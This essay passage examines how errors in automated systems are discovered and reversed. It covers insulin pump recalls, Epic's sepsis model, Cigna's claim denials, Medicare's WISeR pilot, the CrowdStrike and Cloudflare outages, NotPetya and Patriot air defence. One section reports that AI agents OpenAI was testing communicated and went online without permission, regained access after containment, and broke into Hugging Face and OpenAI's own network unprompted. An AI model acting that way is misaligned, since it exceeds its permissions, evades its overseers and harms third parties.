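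HealthDay reported that the Abbott recall covered about 3 million sensors, and that only about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States. Roughly half of the sensors had already been used or had expired when the alert appeared, according to an estimate on the news summary site Particle.news. People wear each sensor for about two weeks and then throw it away, so a recall can only reach the unused ones.

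In February 2026, Medtronic began a recall of insulin pumps over a fault not caused by software. Because of gravity, the pumps can deliver too much insulin when they are above the place where the tube enters the body, and too little when they are below it. RegDataLab's *Z-1742-2026* (2026) lists three series of pumps, covering several generations of the product, all of which had been subject to this effect since they were first used.

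Late discovery did more than speed to prevent reversal in these recalls. A torn pod would deprive its wearer of insulin even if the program set doses only once an hour. An overdose is hard to reverse mainly because the insulin can't be removed from the body. Fast communication may even have helped with the Omnipod repair, because Insulet began messaging people as they activated a pod from an affected lot. In May, Insulet also recalled other pods for a tear in a different part of the tube, with 24 serious injuries reported, according to another of the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notices.

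### The Epic sepsis model

A pump acts on its own readings, but hospital prediction tools mostly give advice, so a doctor can ignore a bad prediction. The most thoroughly studied tool predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

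Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's record and updated it as new information came in. If the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital, staff received an alert.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model (an independent test on patients the developer had not used) in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis at the alert threshold they examined, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Its AUROC was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so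 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

Validations of the model elsewhere produced figures from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not assume that another hospital's result, good or bad, applied to its own patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so some of the alerts gave them no new information.

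In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 filled wards with patients whose fevers and fast breathing resembled the signs of sepsis. At 24 US hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent around the arrival of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, according to a count published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. Some of these alerts may have been right, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

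Halting the software was fairly simple because doctors could go on diagnosing sepsis without it. Its other fault, missing cases, took longer to discover. Staff noticed the excess alerts within weeks because each one interrupted someone, but a missed case produced no alert. It took a research project, the 2021 validation, to reveal the problem. The validation used records from before the pandemic, so the model had been missing most sepsis cases at that threshold while the hospital was using it.

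Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including the University of Michigan. The new version had a higher AUROC at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

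The model still raises many false alarms. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged turned out to have sepsis, so staff would have to assess four to eight patients to find one case. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

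The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, about 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the hospital had that result, and the study left them out.

For the cases the model did catch, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, which left ample time for a doctor to look at the patient. The software was hard to correct mainly because its errors were discovered late and it was then replaced slowly, not because it worked too fast. In August 2025, four years after the critical validation, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used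 the original.

Hospitals had also grown more dependent on the alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently, so that neither could influence doctors, but they could not because the four health systems relied on the alerts in caring for patients. One of the four was Michigan, where the hospital had managed without them in 2020.

### How many patients it takes to notice

The 2026 study measured how well the new model predicts sepsis, but not whether using it reduces deaths, which would be much harder to establish. Many people with sepsis die even with good care, so a doctor can learn almost nothing about the model from one death. Of the 7,401 visits with sepsis in the study, 755 (about 10 per cent) ended in death in hospital.

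Suppose that a fault in a prediction tool delays treatment and raises that figure to 11 per cent. Researchers want to compare hospitals that have the faulty tool with similar hospitals that do not. The number of sepsis patients they need in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the normal death rate and p₂ is the raised one. The 7.85 reflects two customary choices: a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.10 and 0.11, the answer is about 14,750 patients in each group.

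The table shows how long each health system would take to treat that many patients with the faulty tool, at the rate the system contributed sepsis cases to the study.

| Health system | Sepsis cases a month | Time to reach 14,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | 134 | 9.2 years |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 147 | 8.4 years |
| University of Michigan | 336 | 3.7 years |
| Emory Healthcare (six hospitals) | 940 | 1.3 years |
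| All four together | 1,557 | 9.5 months |

By the time the group was large enough, the fault would have caused about 148 extra deaths, and nobody could tell which of the roughly 1,620 deaths those were. A fault that raised the death rate to 15 per cent would be detected much sooner, because it would require only about 680 patients in each group, which Michigan would see in two months. The required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in death rates, so small harms can go undetected for a very long time.

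Running the software ten times more slowly would not change any of these numbers. Sharing data would help a lot, as the last row shows. Starting a staged rollout with a small group protects other patients from a serious fault, but it takes longer to reveal a minor one.

The calculation also rests on some generous assumptions. One is that outcomes are known immediately. The study's death rate of about 12 per cent among sepsis cases counted deaths within 30 days, so a hospital that looks only at deaths on its wards will miss some of the harm. Another is that there is a comparison group of patients whose doctors do not have the tool. If every hospital in a group installs the same version on the same day, managers can compare the results only with earlier months, when there may have been less flu or more nurses.

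The same difficulty arises with medical devices. If each of the 476 Omnipod injuries involved one pod, there was about one injury for every 2,600 pods recalled. A clinic with 100 wearers uses roughly 1,000 pods a month. Even if all of them came from affected lots, its staff would see a serious injury only every two or three months, and a wearer can develop ketoacidosis for other reasons, such as an infection. Only the manufacturer or the regulator could collect enough reports to see a pattern.

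Some errors never get into the data. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests for infection and given antibiotics. If the model gives no alert and the doctor also overlooks the infection, the patient does not count as a missed case. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, which may make a false alarm look correct. The researchers acknowledged both problems. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, so it is less likely that the alerts distorted the results much, but this check would not reveal cases that doctors had been missing all along.

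### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

At the American insurer Cigna, wrong refusals to pay could stand because most patients never challenged them. Wrong decisions about insurance payments should be much easier to find and repair than medical errors, because a reviewer can judge the decision from the file without waiting to see how the patient fares, and an insurer can pay a bill late.

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would accept certain tests and treatments. If a doctor's claim paired a test with a diagnosis not on the list, the program marked it for refusal. Company doctors formally approved each refusal, but former employees said they signed them in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that 50 took about ten seconds. Over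 two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests when the doctor enters the right diagnosis code. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That distinction is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill and might hesitate to have the next test.

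At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna aimed to review each request for advance approval in four minutes, according to later ProPublica reporting reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At that pace, the same refusals would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. Processing a conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. Faster processing made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million.

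Speed therefore explains much of the volume, but not why the refusals stood. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals went unchallenged. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Another company doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

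Appeals are a poor guide to how many of the other refusals were wrong. ProPublica reported that the US congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited figures showing that about 80 per cent of appeals against certain denials of advance approval succeeded. She worried that PxDx was leaving patients to pay for care that their insurance should have covered. But those denials came from a different process, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Independent doctors could get a much better estimate by reviewing refusals chosen at random. With 400 refusals, far fewer than the 14,750 sepsis patients in each group, they could estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points.

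Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argued that PxDx broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna answered that PxDx was a standard review much like those at other insurers, Healthcare Dive reported. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some parts of the lawsuit and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the refusals were wrong.

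The errors were hard to reverse more because they were found late than because the decisions were fast. In this case, Cigna could largely have avoided the delay, since it had the files and could have checked a sample in any month. It had little financial reason to do so because it saved money when a wrong refusal went unnoticed.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, the US government began WISeR, a pilot with similar incentives in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The pilot requires doctors in six states to get approval before giving certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. They are paid a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A human clinician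 must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The most visible problem so far has been delay. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but on 6 February the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS found that the Arizona contractor had sent no letters at all. Both companies blamed early technical problems and said they had fixed most or all of them.

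The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the records as evidence of widespread delays and denials. According to the records, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, also warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer planned to approve every request until the software was ready, which is much safer for patients than making them wait, but doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits by March.

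Late approval does not undo the pain a patient endured while waiting. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, describes a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. WISeR's contractor denied his injection on 4 March, and he won approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. The injection helped him walk again, but by then he had cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. The report also gives an average wait of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's hospitals.

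Some evidence suggests that human review matters when clinicians have time for it. In Texas, contractors approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after a physician reviewed them again, according to *Washington Post* figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians reversed more than half of the initial refusals. Some of those refusals may have been due to missing paperwork rather than a wrong medical judgement, so the figures do not measure how often the AI was mistaken.

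Unlike most hospital software, WISeR has a comparison group. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in treatment in the six states with changes in the rest of the country, and published the results in October. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states, and the other treatments on the list fell by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in treatments that did not yet need approval. The approval requirement therefore probably caused the fall.

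The gap for injections narrowed from about 21 per cent in the first three months to 9 per cent in the next three, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. Some of the early fall may therefore have been due to delays while contractors worked through their backlogs and doctors learned the new procedure. The gap for the other treatments hardly changed.

The study could not determine whether patients had needed the missing treatments, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* makes clear. CMS designed the pilot to reduce waste, and some of the treatments probably were wasteful. When it announced WISeR, the agency cited an earlier approval scheme for routine ambulance journeys, which had not led to more emergency care, hospital stays or deaths (Federal Register, 2025). Those are reasonable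 measures for ambulance journeys, but they could easily miss the harm from an untreated bad back, which is very painful but seldom puts anyone in hospital.

Better data on the decisions would help. In June, members of Congress were still asking CMS for average decision times, denial rates and appeal rates (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot.

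WISeR was too slow for the patients in the queue, and a faster system would have spared them some pain. The contractors' wrongful denials are again hard to reverse because they are discovered late, and nobody yet knows how many patients they affected. Both problems would matter more if CMS widened the pilot. A June 2025 planning document, among the records EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions, though the official in charge said in June 2026 that he was not considering changes to the list of services. A 15-day wait is miserable for someone with back pain, but it could deprive a cancer patient of the chance of effective treatment.

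## Cybersecurity: faulty updates and automated attacks

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed millions of computers. The crashes were much easier to notice than a wrongly refused back injection, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. Many customers still needed days to recover, so most of the delay came from repairing the computers rather than from discovering the fault.

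### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint protection product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It releases files of detection rules much more often. In 2024 it did not stage these releases, and customers had little control over when the files arrived.

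The faulty file, Channel File 291, held rules of this kind, stored as data rather than program code. The sensor compared activity on the computer with patterns in the file to detect attackers misusing the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to each other.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for the rules, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, accessed memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed.

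A checking program had approved the new rule because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested the template in March and released four earlier rules without trouble. Those successes gave staff more confidence in the next release, although none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part. The mistake had been in place since the sensor version of 28 February, long before anything triggered it, as with the old code on Knight Capital's servers.

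When an ordinary program reads the wrong memory, usually only that program crashes. But part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike puts it there so that it can monitor every program and start before malicious software does. A crashed computer therefore restarted, loaded Falcon early on, and crashed again.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows machines that were online during that time could receive it. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute it was available. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

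Withdrawing the faulty update protected machines that came online later, but it could not fix those that crashed before they could download the correction. Some computers managed to download it after repeated restarts, and Stanford University IT warned users in *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* that it might take 15 to 20. On the others, someone had to start Windows in a stripped-down repair mode and delete the faulty file. Vadim Vladimirskiy, head of the virtual desktop firm Nerdio, told Dark Reading that technicians could not do this remotely because networking did not work in that mode. Nerdio's own cloud desktops were easy to repair because staff could restore an earlier copy without physical access to a machine.

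### 8.5 million repairs

At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed. Disk encryption locked them, so staff had to enter a 48-character code into each one, and each repair took 15 to 20 minutes, according to Healthcare Brew's *A look at how Mass General Brigham recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). At Duke, in North Carolina, each machine took five to eight minutes, according to The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024). The table shows these times multiplied by the number of machines.

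| Minutes per machine | Work for 45,000 machines | Work for 8.5 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,750 hours | 0.7 million hours |
| 8 | 6,000 hours | 1.1 million hours |
| 15 | 11,250 hours | 2.1 million hours |
| 20 | 15,000 hours | 2.8 million hours |

One person working 1,800 hours a year would need between about 400 and 1,600 years to repair all 8.5 million computers. The true total was probably lower because some machines recovered by restarting, though the estimate also leaves out the time technicians spent walking between machines and looking up codes. The work took days because thousands of organisations did it at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that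 did was lower.

Adam Landman, the chief information officer at Mass General Brigham, learned of the outage from a phone call at 1:45 a.m. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file 18 minutes earlier. His team set a 5 a.m. deadline to decide on the day's planned operations, and postponed everything that was not essential. Staff could read electronic records but not add to them, so they wrote on paper until 11 p.m., though most had little experience of doing so. Then they had to type up the day's notes, which often did not match the layout of the electronic forms.

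The hospital group's technicians sped up the repair by writing a script that dealt with the encryption in a few clicks. They put it on USB sticks that any employee could use, and staff restored about 2,000 computers an hour at the peak. At 20 minutes per machine, that pace would have required about 670 people working without a break. Duke's technicians, well over 100 of them, repaired the critical machines first and made sure every unit got half its computers back. A ward can probably do much more than half its work with half its computers, so the order of repairs mattered as well as the speed.

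The best evidence on hospitals in general comes from a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers repeatedly probed hospitals' internet-facing systems from outside, including those that exchange patient records, and looked for services that had stopped responding. Of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe, 759 (34 per cent) had some disruption. Of the 1,098 interrupted services they counted, 239 (22 per cent) were patient-facing, which is consistent with the "more than a fifth" in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

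This method covers many hospitals without relying on them to admit problems. But the probes could not show why a service had stopped responding, and some failures may have come from a separate outage of Microsoft's cloud in the central United States that same night. The probes also could not detect computers not connected directly to the internet, such as those on wards. The count of 759 could therefore be too high or too low, and it does not measure harm to patients. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported effects ranging from none to cancelled procedures and diverted patients. Some hospitals were affected only because local emergency call centres were down.

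If the file had spread a tenth as fast and CrowdStrike had still withdrawn it after 78 minutes, about 850,000 machines would have crashed. The crisis would have been much smaller, but each machine would still have needed a visit from a technician. The speed of the spread explains how many repairs were needed, while the time each one took depended on where in the computer the fault lay.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

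Sixteen months later, another security company, Cloudflare, sent a bad file to its whole network. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its tools uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a list of features to examine, which Cloudflare's software updates every five minutes to keep up with attackers.

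On 18 November, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the list, which grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the limit set in the traffic-handling software. The software failed when it read the list, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31 (Cloudflare, 2025).

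Finding the cause took far longer than detecting the failure. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some runs produced a good list and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which ordinary software faults seldom cause. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. Staff suspected a huge attack and first tried to fix a different service that was showing symptoms. By 13:37 they were confident that the list was the cause, and at 14:24 they stopped sending out new ones. They then distributed an older, working copy and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back by 17:06.

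Cloudflare took 176 minutes to withdraw its file, more than twice as long as CrowdStrike, but recovered fully within three hours of withdrawing it. Its servers had stayed on and it controlled all of them, so a few engineers could repair the whole network remotely. CrowdStrike's file had disabled other people's computers, which the company could no longer reach.

Cloudflare's dependence on its own systems slowed its response. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing similar failures, reports that its security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Many customers also could not log in to change their sites' settings when they most needed to, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and that product was down too.

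### NotPetya and the race to patch

Malicious software can be much harder to contain than a faulty file because its makers can design it to resist removal. Some of it also spreads without further instructions from them.

The most destructive example so far began on 27 June 2017, when attackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to deliver the NotPetya malware, which then copied itself across each company's network. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that NotPetya took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

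The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which its chairman said took ten days. Mass General Brigham had the same number of crashed computers, but most of its systems were running again within about two days. The hospital group's data was intact behind the encryption, whereas NotPetya had made Maersk's unreadable. Maersk also lost nearly all the servers that controlled who could log in to its network. One copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, so its survival did not depend on anyone reacting within 45 seconds, which would have been impossible.

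More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for one of the flaws it used. Patching would not have stopped NotPetya completely, because it also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that had the patch. But companies had a fair chance to limit the spread by installing the patch in those months, and today they may have much less time to do so.

A patch protects those who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the software before and after the change, then attack computers that don't have the patch yet. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI is uncovering many more flaws, all of which need patches. She noted that openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced ones, so attackers will soon have similar tools. The week before, the heads of the cyber agencies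 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had said that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

Suppose that a company patches 10,000 computers at a steady rate over 14 days. The share still unpatched when a working attack appears is

1 − t / T,

where t is the time until the attack appears and T is the time the company needs to patch everything. If attackers need seven days, 5,000 computers are still open to them. If they need only one day, about 9,300 are. To get back to 5,000, the company would have to finish in two days instead of 14, which leaves much less time to test whether the patch breaks anything.

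In early December 2025, developers disclosed a serious flaw in React, software that many websites use, and Amazon's security staff reported attempts to exploit it within hours. Cloudflare hurried to protect its customers. It rolled out the main protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool did not work with the change, so engineers turned the tool off using a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that websites accounting for about 28 per cent of its traffic went down for 25 minutes.

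The engineers had good reason to hurry, but the change that caused the outage was not urgent. Cloudflare later concluded that changing settings almost instantly is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and decided to send out settings in stages, as it already did with software. CrowdStrike made the same decision about its detection rules. Neither company has shown that a delay of minutes or hours would never let an attack through. A vendor can count the machines it crashes much more easily than the machines a faster update would have protected.

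Customers have little choice but to trust vendors' judgement. Fortune (2024) described a New York law firm with more than 30 security tools from various suppliers. The firm could hardly test every update before attackers struck, and relying on automatic updates was "almost like a calculated risk".

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No person had told them to attack it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

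| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Agents' activity causes an outage in an internal OpenAI service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unknown party |
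| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation, and staff start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges its role, having notified Hugging Face |

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It did so without knowing who was responsible, and by 16 July it had reported the intrusion to the police, The Record noted. But it could only shut the agents out of its own systems. They went on to attack OpenAI's internal network between 13 and 19 July, because the people who could stop them did not yet know what the agents were doing.

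OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after the first signs. Slower agents would have given Hugging Face more time to shut them out before they got far, but might not have helped OpenAI much. Someone at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer's warning about cooling water passed between departments without being resolved in much the same way.

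OpenAI concluded that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Faster monitoring could well have shortened the attack and might have caught the unauthorised messages in May, but it would not have been enough if staff had again failed to recognise what an alert meant.

Finding out what the agents had done took longer still. Dubach traces how Hugging Face's public account changed in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In its first notice, the company described access to limited internal data and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July. The company later corrected the length of the attack and, on 30 July, the role that outside organisations had played. Dubach thinks the company was right to be cautious in the first notice, but this caution left customers for eleven days with only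 a rough idea of what they might need to repair.

### When automatic defences block the wrong systems

Attacks that move this fast are a good reason to let software respond on its own. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) compares a company's defences to fast and slow human thinking. The slow part is the security team, which collects and reasons about information from the whole network and may face hundreds of decisions during an attack. The fast part is software on each system. It measures whether the system is behaving as its designers intended, and isolates or restarts the affected component if the measurements cross a limit the owner has set.

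This software can respond without identifying whether the cause is an attacker or an ordinary fault. Finner and colleagues also propose restarting components regularly from a copy that the manufacturer has declared secure. If a component restarts every night, a malicious program that exists only in its memory can survive for a day at most, even if nobody notices it. Regular restarts are therefore one of the few remedies that help against attacks discovered late as well as fast ones. They do not remove the flaw that let the attacker in or recover stolen data. TNO, the Dutch research organisation where Finner and colleagues work, has built a proof of concept for cloud software, but they acknowledge that most knowledge in the field is still conceptual.

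Automatic defences can also misidentify healthy systems as dangerous. In April 2010, the security company McAfee released an update that misidentified an essential part of Windows XP as a virus. Its software removed the file, and many computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The effects resembled those of the CrowdStrike outage, but McAfee's software had followed its rules correctly.

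When software blocks real users by mistake, the problem can be less obvious than a crash. During Cloudflare's November outage, an older version of its software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, the score of an almost certain bot. Cloudflare acknowledged that websites set to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Website owners who saw fewer visitors but no error messages might have taken a while to suspect the bot filter.

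Even a very accurate detector will isolate many healthy machines, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. That is 10 false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If the company has one real infection in a month and the detector catches it, only one of that month's 301 alarms is correct.

It may still be sensible to isolate every laptop the detector flags. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, C the cost of cutting off a healthy machine, and L the extra loss if a real attack continues until a person responds. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must be greater than

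C / (C + L).

If cutting off a laptop wastes $100 of someone's time (C) and waiting would let an infection do $50,000 of damage (L), the threshold for isolating it is about a 0.2 per cent chance of infection. The company should isolate the laptops despite 300 false alarms a month. For a hospital's records server, C might be as large as L, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent, so the same detector should alert a person instead. Faster attacks increase L and good backups reduce C, so both strengthen the case for acting automatically.

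This calculation treats each mistake as separate. A bad detection rule can flag all 10,000 laptops at once, and losing them all together costs far more than 10,000 times $100 if the company can no longer operate. A limit on how many machines the software may isolate without approval would contain that damage, but it would also delay the response to a real attack that had reached most of the network, because a person would have to approve isolating any machines beyond the limit. The cost also depends on whether staff can undo the isolation remotely. Security tools commonly leave an isolated laptop connected to their own control system, so staff can release it from there, whereas they had to visit the computers that McAfee and CrowdStrike disabled.

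On a ship, the damage can be physical. Finner and colleagues want automatic defences to respond in proportion to the threat and to take account of the ship's current mission. If a navigation computer behaves oddly in port, the software can restart it at once, but in a narrow channel it may need to have a replacement running first.

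## Air defence and the human supervisor with seconds to decide

A security program that isolates a healthy laptop may cost someone a morning's work, but an air-defence system that makes the same kind of mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Armies therefore give human operators the power to refuse a shot. American crews had that power during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but their missiles still destroyed two aircraft from their own side.

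### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

The Patriot is a US Army ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds an object and follows its path, which appears on the crew's screen as a track. Software classifies the track, partly from the way the object flies. The system also sends a coded radio signal, called IFF (identification friend or foe), to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. The crew combine these results with information from other units and apply their rules on when they may fire.

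A switch sets the Patriot system to semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can still abort the missile in flight, so the decision to fire becomes irreversible a little after launch. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years.

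Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and the software is more likely to misread a track. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the Army trusted it far too much after the war. He described the dangers in a 1992 paper but didn't persuade anyone.

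The Army had good reason to want automation. In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply, so they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The crew had followed their rules, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force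 Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

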